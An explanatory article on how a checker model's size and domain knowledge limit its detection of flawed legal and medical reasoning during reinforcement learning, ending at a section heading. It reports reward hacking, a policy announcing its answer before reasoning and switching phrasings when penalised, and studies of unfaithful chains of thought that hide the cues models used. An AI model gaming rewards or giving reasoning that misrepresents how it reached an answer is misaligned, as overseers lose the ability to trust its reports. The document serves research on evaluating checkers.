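# How a reward model's size and domain knowledge limit its detection of plausible reasoning shortcuts

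## Why the reasoning needs checking when models train on exam questions

After a large language model's initial training, developers often improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions and is rewarded for good attempts. The model in training is the policy, and anything that scores its output to set the reward is a checker. Where a question has a known answer, the checker can be a few lines of code that compare the policy's final answer with a key. There is no key for the rationale, the written reasoning before that answer, so developers who want to reward good reasoning usually have a second language model score it. This is hard in law and medicine, because the second model may be too small to follow the argument, or may follow it but lack the knowledge to detect a rule that the policy invented.

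### Rewarding the final answer

The usual way to train models on exam questions is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes, software extracts the final answer from a response, compares it with the reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made this method popular, and most open reasoning models now rely on it. It is cheap and doesn't need a human to read the responses.

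Turning ones and zeros into changes in the policy takes an algorithm, and the common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. Each answer then gets a score, its advantage:

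advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an example in which four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The size of the change depends on how rare success was. If one answer in six is right, the mean is about 0.17 and the standard deviation about 0.37, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +2.2 and each wrong answer about −0.45. If all six succeed or all six fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question.

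When only the final answer earns reward, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a response reaches the right answer through muddled reasoning, training therefore reinforces the reasoning too. Lucky guesses are reinforced more strongly on hard questions. When five attempts in six fail, a correct guess receives an advantage of +2.2. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including errors.

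### Kinds of checker, kinds of error

An outcome reward model scores a response by its end result, while a process reward model scores the steps of the rationale. For questions about images, *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) uses a process reward model that marks each step true or false and averages the marks. *DeepSeekMath* describes how step scores enter GRPO. Each token receives the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so the policy can be penalised for a bad step even in a response that ends well. The third common type is the language-model judge, a general model with written instructions for grading. It writes a short assessment and a score, which software then extracts.

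People usually describe the size of such models by parameter count, the number of values that training adjusts. A "7B" model has about seven billion parameters, which is mid-sized for a checker. Parameter count is a rough proxy for capacity, meaning how much a checker can work out from the text it is given. Domain knowledge consists of the facts and rules of a field that the text does not contain. Larger models tend to have more of both, so when a checker fails, it is hard to tell which it lacked.

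A checker can accept a rationale it should reject (a false acceptance) or reject one it should accept (a false rejection). Gupta and Joshi call these errors false positives and false negatives, and add that their number depends on what the designer meant to reward. An accurate answer key produces no false acceptances if the aim is only a right answer, but if the aim is valid reasoning, it produces one every time flawed steps end at the right answer. How often that happens depends heavily on the kind of question.

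### Why law and medicine train on exams

In mathematics and programming, software can often test the work itself by running a program or checking a formal proof, but there is no such test for a legal opinion or a diagnosis. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *CLARITY* that high-quality training data in law and medicine is scarce and comes largely from professional qualification exams, mostly in multiple-choice form.

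Exam collections are large. *JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) contains 26,365 questions from China's national judicial examination and from practice websites. Only about a tenth of candidates pass the examination, which is required to become a lawyer or judge. Each question has four options, and about half the questions have more than one right option, so there are fifteen possible answers to each. In *Med-RLVR* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 10,178 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

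Lin and colleagues trained a model on the legal questions without answer options, rewarding it only when its free-form answer exactly matched the reference. The share of questions it answered both correctly and without contradicting itself fell slightly, from 28.5% before training to 25.6% after, whereas training with the options raised it to 45.0%. A correct free-form legal answer can be worded in many ways, and exact matching rejects most of them.

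Multiple-choice options add another problem, because a policy can reason badly and still pick the right one. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) splits the chance of a reward into the chance that the policy reasons soundly and picks the right option, and the chance that it reasons badly and picks the right option anyway, which is the spurious reward. Suppose a policy reasons soundly and answers correctly on 40 attempts in 100, and guesses blindly among four options on the other 60. The guesses yield 15 right answers, so 15 of its 55 rewards, or 27%, go to bad reasoning. If the wrong options are so weak that the policy can rule out two of them even with poor reasoning, the guesses yield 30 right answers and the share rises to 43%. With an unlimited range of answers, the share would be close to zero.

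Models trained on exam questions score lower when the wrong options are weak. Guo and colleagues cut a broad exam benchmark down to two options per question, keeping either the most or the least tempting wrong option, and trained two models on each version. One model reached 47.0% accuracy with the most tempting options and 39.9% with the least tempting, while the other reached 53.2% and 49.4%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the quality of the wrong options matters more than their number. This may slightly understate the importance of number, since the second model also gained about six points when it trained on ten options instead of two, though they attribute this gain mainly to the match with a ten-option test.

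Partway through training on multiple-choice questions, Zhang and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model began to open its reasoning with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C" and to explain afterwards, in far fewer words than before. The explanation came after the answer, so it could not have led to it. This is reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. When the team penalised the habit, the model switched to other phrasings that revealed the answer early. They report that nobody had observed this in mathematics or coding, and suspect that the answer options in the prompt are the cause.

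*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast between large and small answer spaces. It reports how often right answers came with flawed reasoning in two tasks. In the first, models solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a strong model compared each solution with a reference solution. Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested, because it is difficult to reach the correct number by chance. In the second, models read two responses to a request, criticised both and named the better one. Only two verdicts were possible, and flawed critiques accompanied 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a seven-billion-parameter model built for judging.

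Some of that gap may come from how it was measured. A critique counted as sound when its main points resembled a human critic's, but two careful critics can dislike a response for different reasons, whereas a mathematical step is either valid or invalid. Still, people who train models on mathematics act as if the answer space matters, since Wang and colleagues note that they usually delete multiple-choice problems from their data or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions. People who train models on law and medicine have less room to do that, because exams make up most of the data.

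### The pilot on Chinese judicial exam questions

Lin and colleagues studied how rewarding only the final answer affects legal reasoning. They used GRPO to train a model on the case-analysis questions in JEC-QA, which describe a dispute or a crime and ask how the law applies. As training went on, they had DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judge whether each rationale agreed with the answer that followed it, but not whether the rationale got the law right. Accuracy rose throughout, and the share of responses whose rationale contradicted their own answer rose from 7% to 31%.

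One of the trained model's responses contains such a contradiction. In the exam question, Company A has borrowed equipment from Company B and agrees to buy it, and they agree orally that B keeps ownership until A pays. A fire then destroys the equipment. According to the exam key, A bears the loss (option A) and must still pay the price (option C). In its rationale, the model marks option C as incorrect, reasoning that burnt equipment has no value and so nobody owes anything for it. It marks option D, that the ownership clause had to be in writing, as correct. It then answers "AC", which matches the key and earns the full reward.

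Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model, chose the right options on 29.3% of the validation questions. Answer-only training raised this to 58.5%. The share of responses that were right and also had reasoning consistent with the answer rose less, from 28.5% to 45.0%. So nearly 13 of the 29 points gained came from right answers with inconsistent reasoning. After training, 285 of the 1,236 right answers had reasoning that contradicted them.

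Some of the 285 may not be guesses, since a model may have some grasp of the answer that its written reasoning fails to convey. Contradictions were also more common among wrong answers (42%) than correct ones (23%). Lin and colleagues read this as a sign that training left the model hesitant on hard questions and less willing to rule options out. The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.61 with those of a single human annotator on a sample of legal and medical responses, which is decent agreement, but the exact percentages remain uncertain. The same training did less damage in medicine, where contradictions rose from about 11% to 19% while accuracy rose from 49% to 64%.

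Other studies support the direction of the effect. Jia and colleagues trained a model on questions about images with answer-only reward, and average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. When they excluded correct answers that the reasoning did not support, accuracy barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found a milder effect on image and video questions, where GRPO lowered agreement between reasoning and answer from 85.2% to 81.3% on one benchmark and from 82.3% to 79.7% on another. In a related video model, they found that most mismatches instead paired sound reasoning with a wrong answer. Answer-only reward also handles this case badly, because it penalizes the sound reasoning along with the wrong answer.

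A contradiction is easy to see. Even a reader who knows no contract law can notice that the rationale about the burnt equipment rejects an option that the answer then includes. Suppose instead that the model had marked A and C as correct and cited a nonexistent statute to support them. The rationale would agree with the answer and the answer would match the key, so only a reader who knew the law would object. A plausible shortcut is a rationale of this kind, which reads like an expert's but skips, invents or misapplies the step that matters. In substantive reasoning, by contrast, the premises are true in the field and support the answer.

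Lin and colleagues think a checker of about seven billion parameters is large enough to notice contradictions but may lack the domain knowledge to tell substantive reasoning from a plausible shortcut. They offer this as a likely explanation but did not test it by substituting a larger checker. Anyone choosing a checker for legal or medical training therefore has to ask how large it must be to follow the reasoning, what it must know to judge whether the reasoning is true, and whether a larger checker would have that knowledge.

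## Deciding what the checker must detect

The size and domain knowledge a checker needs depend on the faults it must detect. It can notice that a rationale contradicts the answer by reading them, but it needs reasoning to notice a step that doesn't follow and domain knowledge to notice a false rule. A rationale may also have played no part in producing the answer, and the text may contain no sign of this.

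### Four defects

Lin and colleagues sort contradictions into three types. The policy may reject every option in its rationale and then pick one, endorse several options and answer with only some of them, or endorse one option and answer with another. A reader can find each mismatch by comparing the options the rationale endorses with the answer.

Catching an invalid step requires following the argument, not just reading it. In "B owned the equipment, so A bears the loss", the premise and conclusion may both be true, but the premise does not establish the conclusion. Anyone who follows the argument can notice this without knowing the law.

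A false or misapplied rule is harder to detect. Suppose a policy writes that Article 147 of a statute entitles a seller to full payment. The rationale doesn't include the wording of Article 147, so the checker must recall the article or look it up to verify the claim.

The remaining defect is unfaithfulness, where the written reasoning is not what led the model to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, researchers reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right one always had the same letter. Two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often followed the letter, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% when that letter was wrong. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint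 about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note an objection that such tests can overstate the problem, but they regard any notable amount of unfaithfulness as dangerous.

Rerunning the policy with the options reordered or the hint removed exposes some unfaithfulness, but not all of it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who examined its internal activity found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits. That is a valid way to add 36 and 59, so a checker that sees only the text would find no error, and only measurements inside the model can expose the difference between the description and the actual computation.

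A checker may need to detect when a sound rationale does not reflect how the model reached its answer if the checker's reward is used for training. The reward strengthens whatever process produced the answer, and that process may fail on the next question. The need is less obvious outside training. A lawyer, for example, can use a true and well-supported rationale wherever the answer came from.

### The burnt equipment and the Contract Law

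The answer-only model contradicted itself on the exam question about the burnt equipment. Anyone can check the solution to that question against the National People's Congress' *Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (1999). The fire destroyed equipment that Company A had borrowed from Company B and was buying, and B was to remain the owner until A paid.

Under Article 142, the seller bears the risk of loss before delivery and the buyer bears it afterwards. Buyer A already had the equipment, so under Article 140 it counted as delivered when the contract took effect. A therefore bore the risk by the time of the fire (option A) and still owes the price (option C). Option B is wrong because Article 134 allows a seller to keep ownership until the buyer pays, but that does not change who bears the loss. Option D is wrong because Article 134 does not require the ownership clause to be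 in writing, and Article 10 allows oral contracts unless a law, a regulation or the parties themselves require writing.

Lin and colleagues print several models' responses to this question. In its rationale, the answer-only model rejected option C and accepted D, then ended by declaring A and C correct. A checker that compared only the closing line with the answer would miss this contradiction, because it is between that line and the earlier verdicts in the rationale.

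The same response has less visible faults. It first treats the oral ownership clause as valid under Article 134, then later cites the same article as requiring writing. It also puts the risk on A but excuses A from paying. In a sale, bearing the risk means having to pay for goods that no longer exist, so the two claims contradict each other. This error could be classed as either an invalid step or a false rule. A reader who knows what "risk" means in sales law would call it a failure of reasoning, while a reader who doesn't might not notice it. Many real errors are similarly ambiguous, so it is hard to tell how much of a checker's failure is due to capacity and how much to knowledge.

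A second response comes from a model that Lin and colleagues trained to be consistent, but without the preparatory stage of their method. The response lists A and C as correct, then gives each option one sentence. The letters match the answer, and all four verdicts agree with the statute. But the response cites no law and doesn't explain why equipment that A had borrowed counts as delivered, which is the step a student would have to get right. It also rejects option B because B owned the equipment when it burnt, even though option B relies on that fact.

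The response that Lin and colleagues present from their full method, CLARITY, looks far more like a lawyer's. It cites four articles of the Contract Law, but only one contains the rule that the model attributes to it.

| Article | Rule that the model attributes to it | Actual provision |
|---|---|---|
| 141 | After delivery, the buyer generally bears the risk | Where the seller must deliver the goods |
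| 142 | The buyer bears the risk after delivery, unless the law or the parties provide otherwise | The same |
| 147 | If the goods are lost before the buyer has paid, the seller can demand the full price or compensation | The risk passes to the buyer even if the seller fails to hand over the related documents |
| 167 | A seller who keeps ownership must agree with the buyer on how long this lasts | In a sale by instalments, once arrears reach a fifth of the price, the seller can demand the full price or end the contract |

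The model correctly cites Article 142 and quotes its exception for cases where the parties have agreed otherwise. It also describes the ownership clause as a special agreement, but it doesn't explain why the clause fails to trigger the exception. Its error on option D can be detected without legal knowledge. Option D states that the ownership clause should be in writing. The model reaches the same conclusion from Article 167, then gives that conclusion as its reason for marking option D incorrect.

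The untrained model had also cited Article 167 as a rule about retained ownership, but it invented different content for the article. The false association therefore existed before training, and a reward for consistency did nothing to discourage it.

The two consistent responses are awkward to rank because the long one looks more expert but contains more false statements. A checker that rewarded detail and citations but could not verify them would score the long one higher, despite its three wrong citations.

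### The infected knee

In Lin and colleagues' medical example, a 33-year-old man has a fever, a pustular rash and a hot, painful knee. CLARITY's model diagnoses gonorrhoea that has spread beyond the original site, which fits the symptoms. It recommends ceftriaxone by injection plus azithromycin by mouth, but then picks option B, which is cefixime and azithromycin. Cefixime and ceftriaxone have similar names and belong to the same class of antibiotics, but they are different drugs. A reader could find the mismatch by comparing the recommendation with the wording of the option. The untrained model made the same mistake, writing "Ceftriaxone and Azithromycin (B)".

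A check that only compares the chosen letters would pass both this medical response and the long legal one. Lin and colleagues use such a check in training. Their checker lists the options the writer appears to believe correct, and software compares those letters with the answer. The model endorses A and C in the legal response and answers "AC", and it endorses B in the medical one and answers "B". Yet both rationales contain a contradiction that a careful reader with no training in law or medicine could find. Two hand-picked responses can't show how common the problem is, though Lin and colleagues picked these to illustrate better reasoning.

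The medical rationale is also factually wrong. The model cites the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for a regimen of 250 mg of ceftriaxone with either azithromycin or cefixime for infection that has spread. According to CDC's *Gonococcal Infections Among Adolescents and Adults*, the recommended treatment for a patient with these joint and skin symptoms is 1 g of ceftriaxone every 24 hours, with doxycycline added if chlamydia has not been ruled out. CDC's *Gonorrhea / Disseminated Gonococcal Infection (DGI)* lists two alternatives, cefotaxime and ceftizoxime, but not cefixime.

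The model took an older regimen for local gonorrhoea and applied it to a more serious infection that had spread. *Update to CDC's Treatment Guidelines for Gonococcal Infection, 2020* (2020) reports that in 2010 the CDC recommended 250 mg of ceftriaxone with 1 g of azithromycin. Kitsap Public Health's older *Sexually Transmitted Diseases (STD) Treatment Guidelines* lists the same pairing for uncomplicated infections, and allows cefixime with azithromycin as a second choice where ceftriaxone is unavailable. For infection that had spread, an older clinical article, *Hemorrhagic Pustules, Tenosynovitis, and Arthritis*, lists cefixime only as a follow-on after one or two days of injections. A checker that knows only that these drugs treat gonorrhoea would miss the model's error, which is in the dose and in which infections the regimen covers.

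The exam key marks B as correct, but the option closest to current CDC guidance is C, ceftriaxone alone. The CDC no longer recommends cefixime as a first choice, because the bacteria were becoming less susceptible to it, and no longer recommends routinely adding azithromycin. The answer-only model's rationale is closer to this guidance, since it describes ceftriaxone as the standard treatment and cefixime as less effective. However, a policy that followed this reasoning to option C would earn no reward under the key.

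Domain knowledge therefore changes over time, including in law. According to WordDisk's *Contract Law of the People's Republic of China*, the Civil Code replaced the Contract Law on 1 January 2021. A checker that looked up the old exam's article numbers in the current code could reject correct citations. Whoever gives a checker its facts has to match them to the exam's date or correct the answer key.

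### A limit on every checker

Better instructions can make a checker read more closely, but they can't help it distinguish a shortcut from sound reasoning if everything it can work out is the same for both.

Take two groups of rationales, good ones and plausible shortcuts. Let *s* stand for everything the checker can compute about a rationale: which letters it endorses, how long it is, whether its steps follow, whether a citation matches an article the checker remembers. Let P(s) be the share of good rationales with features *s*, and Q(s) the share of shortcuts with the same features. The total variation distance between the groups is

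TV = ½ × the sum over all *s* of |P(s) − Q(s)|

It is 0 when the two groups look identical to the checker and 1 when they have no features in common. Now let a(s) be the probability that the checker accepts a rationale with features *s*. The gap between its acceptance rates is

acceptance of good − acceptance of shortcuts = the sum over all *s* of a(s) × [P(s) − Q(s)]

The gap is largest when the checker accepts every rationale whose features are more common among the good ones and rejects the rest, because the sum then includes only the positive differences. Since P and Q each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences are equal in total size, so the positive ones alone add up to TV. The gap can therefore never exceed TV.

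The balanced error, the average of the false rejection and false acceptance rates, is ½ × (1 − gap). It can't fall below ½ × (1 − TV), and deciding by coin toss gives a balanced error of 50%.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a checker accepts 95% of good rationales and 93% of shortcuts. Its balanced error is the average of 5% wrongly rejected and 93% wrongly accepted, or 49%, which is hardly better than a coin flip even though it accepts nearly every good rationale. Now suppose an added fact lookup exposes 60% of the shortcuts it had accepted and wrongly flags no good rationales. The checker then accepts 37.2% of shortcuts, and its balanced error falls to about 21%. If good rationales and shortcuts are equally common, shortcuts make up 28% of what it accepts, down from almost half. A real lookup would also reject some good rationales, for instance by consulting the wrong edition of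 a statute, so the improvement would be smaller.

Changing the acceptance threshold, or telling the checker to be strict, moves both acceptance rates but can't make the gap between them larger than TV. To raise that limit, the checker needs new features. A larger model, or the same model with longer to reason, may infer more from the same text or recall more law, and a lookup adds outside facts. A false rule like the invented Article 147 is as fluent as a real one and also has an article number, so for a checker without knowledge of the statute, TV is close to zero unless invented rules happen to differ in style from real ones.

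Unfaithfulness is the extreme case. If one policy reasons its way to an answer and another guesses and then writes exactly the same text, the features are identical and the total variation distance is zero. No checker that sees only the text can tell the two policies apart, whatever its size.

One weakness of the limit as a diagnostic tool is that nobody observes TV directly. A measured gap of two points shows that TV is at least 0.02, but TV may be much higher, because the checker may have the features it needs and use them badly. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that a checker lacks knowledge.

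### How often right answers hide flawed reasoning

How much it matters that a checker detects bad rationales depends on how many right answers come with them. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, measured this using 10,734 rationales from three models of seven to eight billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B). The models answered grade-school mathematics problems, science questions and questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The reasoning was flawed in 50% of Mistral's correct answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's. The share was highest on the questions that required combining facts, at 68% on average and 84% for Qwen.

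These figures depend heavily on how Advani defined a flaw. Three language models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and the majority decided the step's score. A rationale counted as flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8. A two-step rationale with one partly flawed step therefore scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a ten-step rationale whose only error is an invented rule scores 0.9 and passes. For a lawyer or doctor, the invented rule would usually be the more serious fault. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss failures of the whole argument.

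On a sample of 500 steps, the judges' agreement was 0.657 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is reasonable agreement, but it doesn't measure whether the judges were right. The paper's appendix also describes a different procedure from its main text. It lists DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judges. The prompt it gives is for checking only whether the supplied context fully supports a step, so a true step that a model drew from memory could fail.

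The mathematics result is the hardest to accept at face value. Between 44% and 63% of the correct answers to grade-school problems counted as flawed, whereas Wang and colleagues found that invalid reasoning behind right answers was extremely rare in competition-style mathematics. In Advani's opening example, a model tries to find 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2, then gets the product wrong and arrives at the correct answer of 12. Errors that cancel out like this are unlikely to explain half of all correct solutions. Many of the flawed solutions probably contain a clumsy or partly wrong step that did not affect the result. The 50–69% range is best read as the share of right answers in which a strict marker would find some fault with the reasoning, which is larger than the share reached by a shortcut.

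Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand. In rationales that the models wrote without extra help, 60% of the flawed steps were calculation errors (including misapplied facts as well as bad arithmetic), 25% contained fabricated information, and 14% were invalid inferences. A checker would need some knowledge of the subject to catch most of the fabrications, mainly reasoning to catch the invalid inferences, and both to catch the range of calculation errors. None of the questions came from law or medicine, where the proportions could be quite different.

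Giving the models reference text improved their step scores on the mathematics and multi-passage questions, while telling them to critique or verify their own work usually made the scores slightly worse. Advani's explanation is that models of this size lack the capacity for real self-review and only produce text that resembles it. The improvement from reference text is harder to attribute to knowledge, because the text for the mathematics problems came from the dataset's own breakdown of the solution. A model given the solution steps needs less reasoning as well as fewer facts.

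Advani trained a small classifier, with about 300,000 parameters, to predict which rationales the judges would count as flawed. Its inputs were a numerical summary of the text's meaning and seven structural measures, such as length and number of steps. It is very unlikely to have followed the arguments, but it caught 87% of the flawed rationales, and 88% of those it flagged were flawed by the judges' standard. In terms of the limit above, the good and flawed rationales were far apart on features that have little to do with whether an argument is valid. The classifier could therefore flag flawed rationales with little compute, as long as the models writing them had not been trained against it. Using it as a source of reward would be risky, because a policy can learn to change the length and layout of its rationales without reasoning any better.

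## Testing whether a checker lacks capacity or knowledge

Advani's small classifier caught most flawed rationales, almost certainly without following their arguments, so a high detection rate doesn't prove that a checker understands what it reads. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a checker that accepts an invented article may not know the statute, or may know it and fail to apply it.

A developer can separate these causes by building pairs of sound and flawed rationales for each defect, measuring false acceptances and false rejections separately, asking the checker about the facts behind each case, and then repeating the test with those facts supplied. If an error disappears in the repeat, the checker probably lacked knowledge; otherwise, it probably lacks capacity.

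### Building matched sets

To make a matched pair, an expert copies a sound rationale and introduces one defect, changing as little else as possible. The table shows this for the question about the burnt equipment, where a sound rationale explains that the equipment counted as delivered because Company A already had it.

| Defect | Change to the sound rationale | Quiz question | Fact supplied in the repeat |
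|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Marks option C as incorrect but still answers "AC" | None | None |
| Invalid step | Argues that A bears the loss because B owned the equipment | Does ownership decide who bears the risk? | Article 142 |
| False rule | Cites Article 147 as giving the seller a right to the price | What does Article 147 provide? | Article 147 |
| Omitted step | Leaves out why the equipment counts as delivered | When does delivery occur if the buyer already has the goods? | Article 140 |

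Unfaithfulness has no row because a faithful and an unfaithful rationale can have identical wording.

Pairing keeps length, tone and the number of citations nearly constant, so a checker can't score well by reacting to style. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar test for a judge of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. No reliable labels existed for errors in real reasoning, so the researchers inserted known errors into valid records, a technique called mutation testing.

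Inserted errors may not resemble the ones a policy makes. For example, the untrained model and the CLARITY model both cited Article 167 as a rule about retained ownership, an error few experts would think to insert. A developer can therefore add some of the policy's own errors to the set and pair each one with the smallest correction an expert can make.

Labels from a single expert are risky, especially for omitted steps. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam essay that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decided the case. One examiner gave it 1 point because of the omission. The other two gave it 7 and 8, and one of them remarked that the section was implicit. Three language models gave it 5.5 or 6, close to the human average of 5.3 but far from the strictest examiner's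 score. Whether a checker was right to pass this essay would depend on which examiner's label the developer used. At least two experts should label each pair independently, and the developer can set aside the pairs on which they disagree.

### Measuring both kinds of error

A single error rate can make two equally good checkers look very different. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports how often several process reward models accepted correct and incorrect steps on the PRMBench benchmark. Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps and 69% of the incorrect ones, while GenPRM-7B accepted 52% and 26%. The gap is 26 points for both models, so both have a balanced error of 37%. GenPRM-7B is stricter, but it is no better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

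Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency of such models partly to their training data. In PRM800K, a widely used collection of labelled reasoning steps, 73% of the steps are correct, so a model trained on it learns to expect correct steps. A developer can reduce the number of wrong steps accepted by raising the score a step needs to pass, though the checker will then reject more correct steps. This requires neither a larger checker nor more knowledge, so it makes sense to try several thresholds before concluding that the checker lacks capacity or knowledge.

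The number of test cases also matters. Suppose a checker detects 94 of 100 contradictions. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the range of true detection rates that fit this result:

range = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate (0.94), *n* is the number of cases (100) and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is roughly 88% to 97%, so the checker may miss between 3 and 12 contradictions in 100. With 47 detected out of 50, the observed rate is the same but the range widens to 84–98%. The range would be wider still if many pairs came from the same exam question, because the checker might fail them all for the same reason.

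A checker can also reject a flawed rationale for the wrong reason, much as the judges that Wang and colleagues tested often reached correct verdicts through flawed critiques. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a stricter scoring rule to test whether judges notice that a document cites a replaced clause. A judge gets credit only if it names the clause and says the problem is that the clause is no longer in force. The equivalent rule for matched sets is to count a rejection as a detection only when the checker identifies the expert's change.

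### The quiz and the repeat

In the quiz, the checker answers questions like those in the table without seeing the statute or the rationale. Open questions work better than multiple-choice ones because their answers are harder to guess. Asking each question in several wordings shows whether the checker recalls the rule reliably.

A model can know a rule and still fail to apply it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports three models' scores on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. All three scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but on the written judgment GPT-4.1 scored 37 points out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the smaller Polish model Bielik 8. Writing a judgment is harder than checking one, but a checker could also pass a knowledge test and still miss a misapplied rule.

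The quiz result therefore has to be read together with the repeat. If a checker fails the quiz question but stops making the error once it has the article, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it passes the question but still makes the error with the article, it had the knowledge but couldn't apply it, which suggests a lack of capacity. If it passes the question but accepts the false rule until it sees the article, it has the knowledge but doesn't recall it while grading, and an instruction to write out the relevant rule first may fix this. If it fails the question and still makes the error with the article, it may lack both knowledge and capacity.

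A developer who supplies a fact also shows the checker where to look. Suppose a checker passes 60 of 100 rationales that contain a false rule, but only 15 when it is given the text of the cited article. Some of the 45 corrections may have come from the hint. To measure this, the developer can ask the checker to examine the citation to that article without supplying the text. If the checker then passes 50, the hint accounts for about 10 of the corrections and the content of the article for about 35. The developer also needs to run the same tests on sound rationales, because a checker that rejects more of those too has only become stricter.

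*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* has a similar design. Seven models, including Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, review the same items under different conditions. In one condition they are given the old and new versions of a clause, and in another they are also given a line from the official record stating the clause's status. Some runs use a damaged record, with a quarter or half of its links missing or 10% false links added. The baseline is a simple lookup in the same record, with no language model. If a judge catches no more outdated clauses than the lookup does, its reasoning has not improved detection beyond what the record alone provides.

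Giving a judge the relevant source material can improve accuracy more than choosing a better judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges with and without the source material that an output was supposed to follow. On one collection, the best judge without the material had a balanced accuracy of 58.7%, and the worst judge with it had 77.5%. The task was to check text against a source, so a judge without the source had little basis for a decision. The difference could be smaller for a legal checker, which may have learned some of the statute during training.

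Supplied text can cause errors too. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded answers to questions about Korean statutes against official reference answers. It agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time, but when the reference answer was short, it tended to mark down responses for being more specific. It also often passed generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry. The repeat should therefore supply the rule that a case depends on, not a reference answer, which would also reveal much of the reasoning, as the reference text in Advani's mathematics problems did.

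A checker can miss some errors even when it has every fact it needs. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a logic puzzle with the rule that anything operational with dispensers is controlled. A model concluded that something was controlled because it was operational and had dispensers, but didn't cite the rule. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges passed it. *LogicGraph* attributes this to the judges' tendency to fill in missing premises. A legal checker with the same tendency might overlook an omitted step more often after seeing the relevant article, because the article would help it fill the gap.

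Before attributing the remaining errors to a lack of capacity, the developer should rerun the checker on those cases with clearer instructions and let it reason at greater length. If this removes an error, the checker had the capacity, but the original set-up didn't use it.

### Detection of contradictions at three sizes

Lin and colleagues tested how well three sizes of the general-purpose model Qwen2.5 detected contradictions between a rationale and its answer. The 0.5-billion-parameter model detected 21% of them, the 1.5-billion model 40%, and the 7-billion model 94%. Detecting a contradiction requires almost no legal or medical knowledge, so the increase is good evidence that capacity limits detection. They conclude that the two smaller models lack the basic language comprehension the task requires.

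They don't report how many contradictions they tested. With 100 per model, the 95% confidence intervals would be 14–30%, 31–50% and 88–97%. These don't overlap, so the ordering would hold even in a fairly small test, though the 94% figure could easily be several points off.

The lack of a false rejection rate is a bigger problem. A legal question has fifteen possible answers, so a checker that listed the endorsed options at random would fail to match the actual answer about 14 times in 15. If the detection test compared letters as CLARITY's training does, this random checker would "detect" 93% of contradictions, almost the same as the seven-billion-parameter model, but it would also reject 93% of consistent rationales. The detection rate alone therefore can't rule out that the seven-billion-parameter model was guessing, though it probably wasn't, because training with it made the policy more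 consistent.

The standard for a contradiction was also imperfect, since it came from another model, DeepSeek-V3. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.61 with those of a human annotator, who judged 100 responses in each field. If both gave yes-or-no verdicts and each flagged a quarter of the responses (about the share that DeepSeek-V3 flagged in the answer-only models' output), they would have agreed on about 85% of all responses. But the human would have flagged only about 71% of the responses that DeepSeek-V3 flagged. A checker that reproduces 94% of DeepSeek-V3's flags may therefore be reproducing some of its mistakes.

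### The same model as a full process reward model

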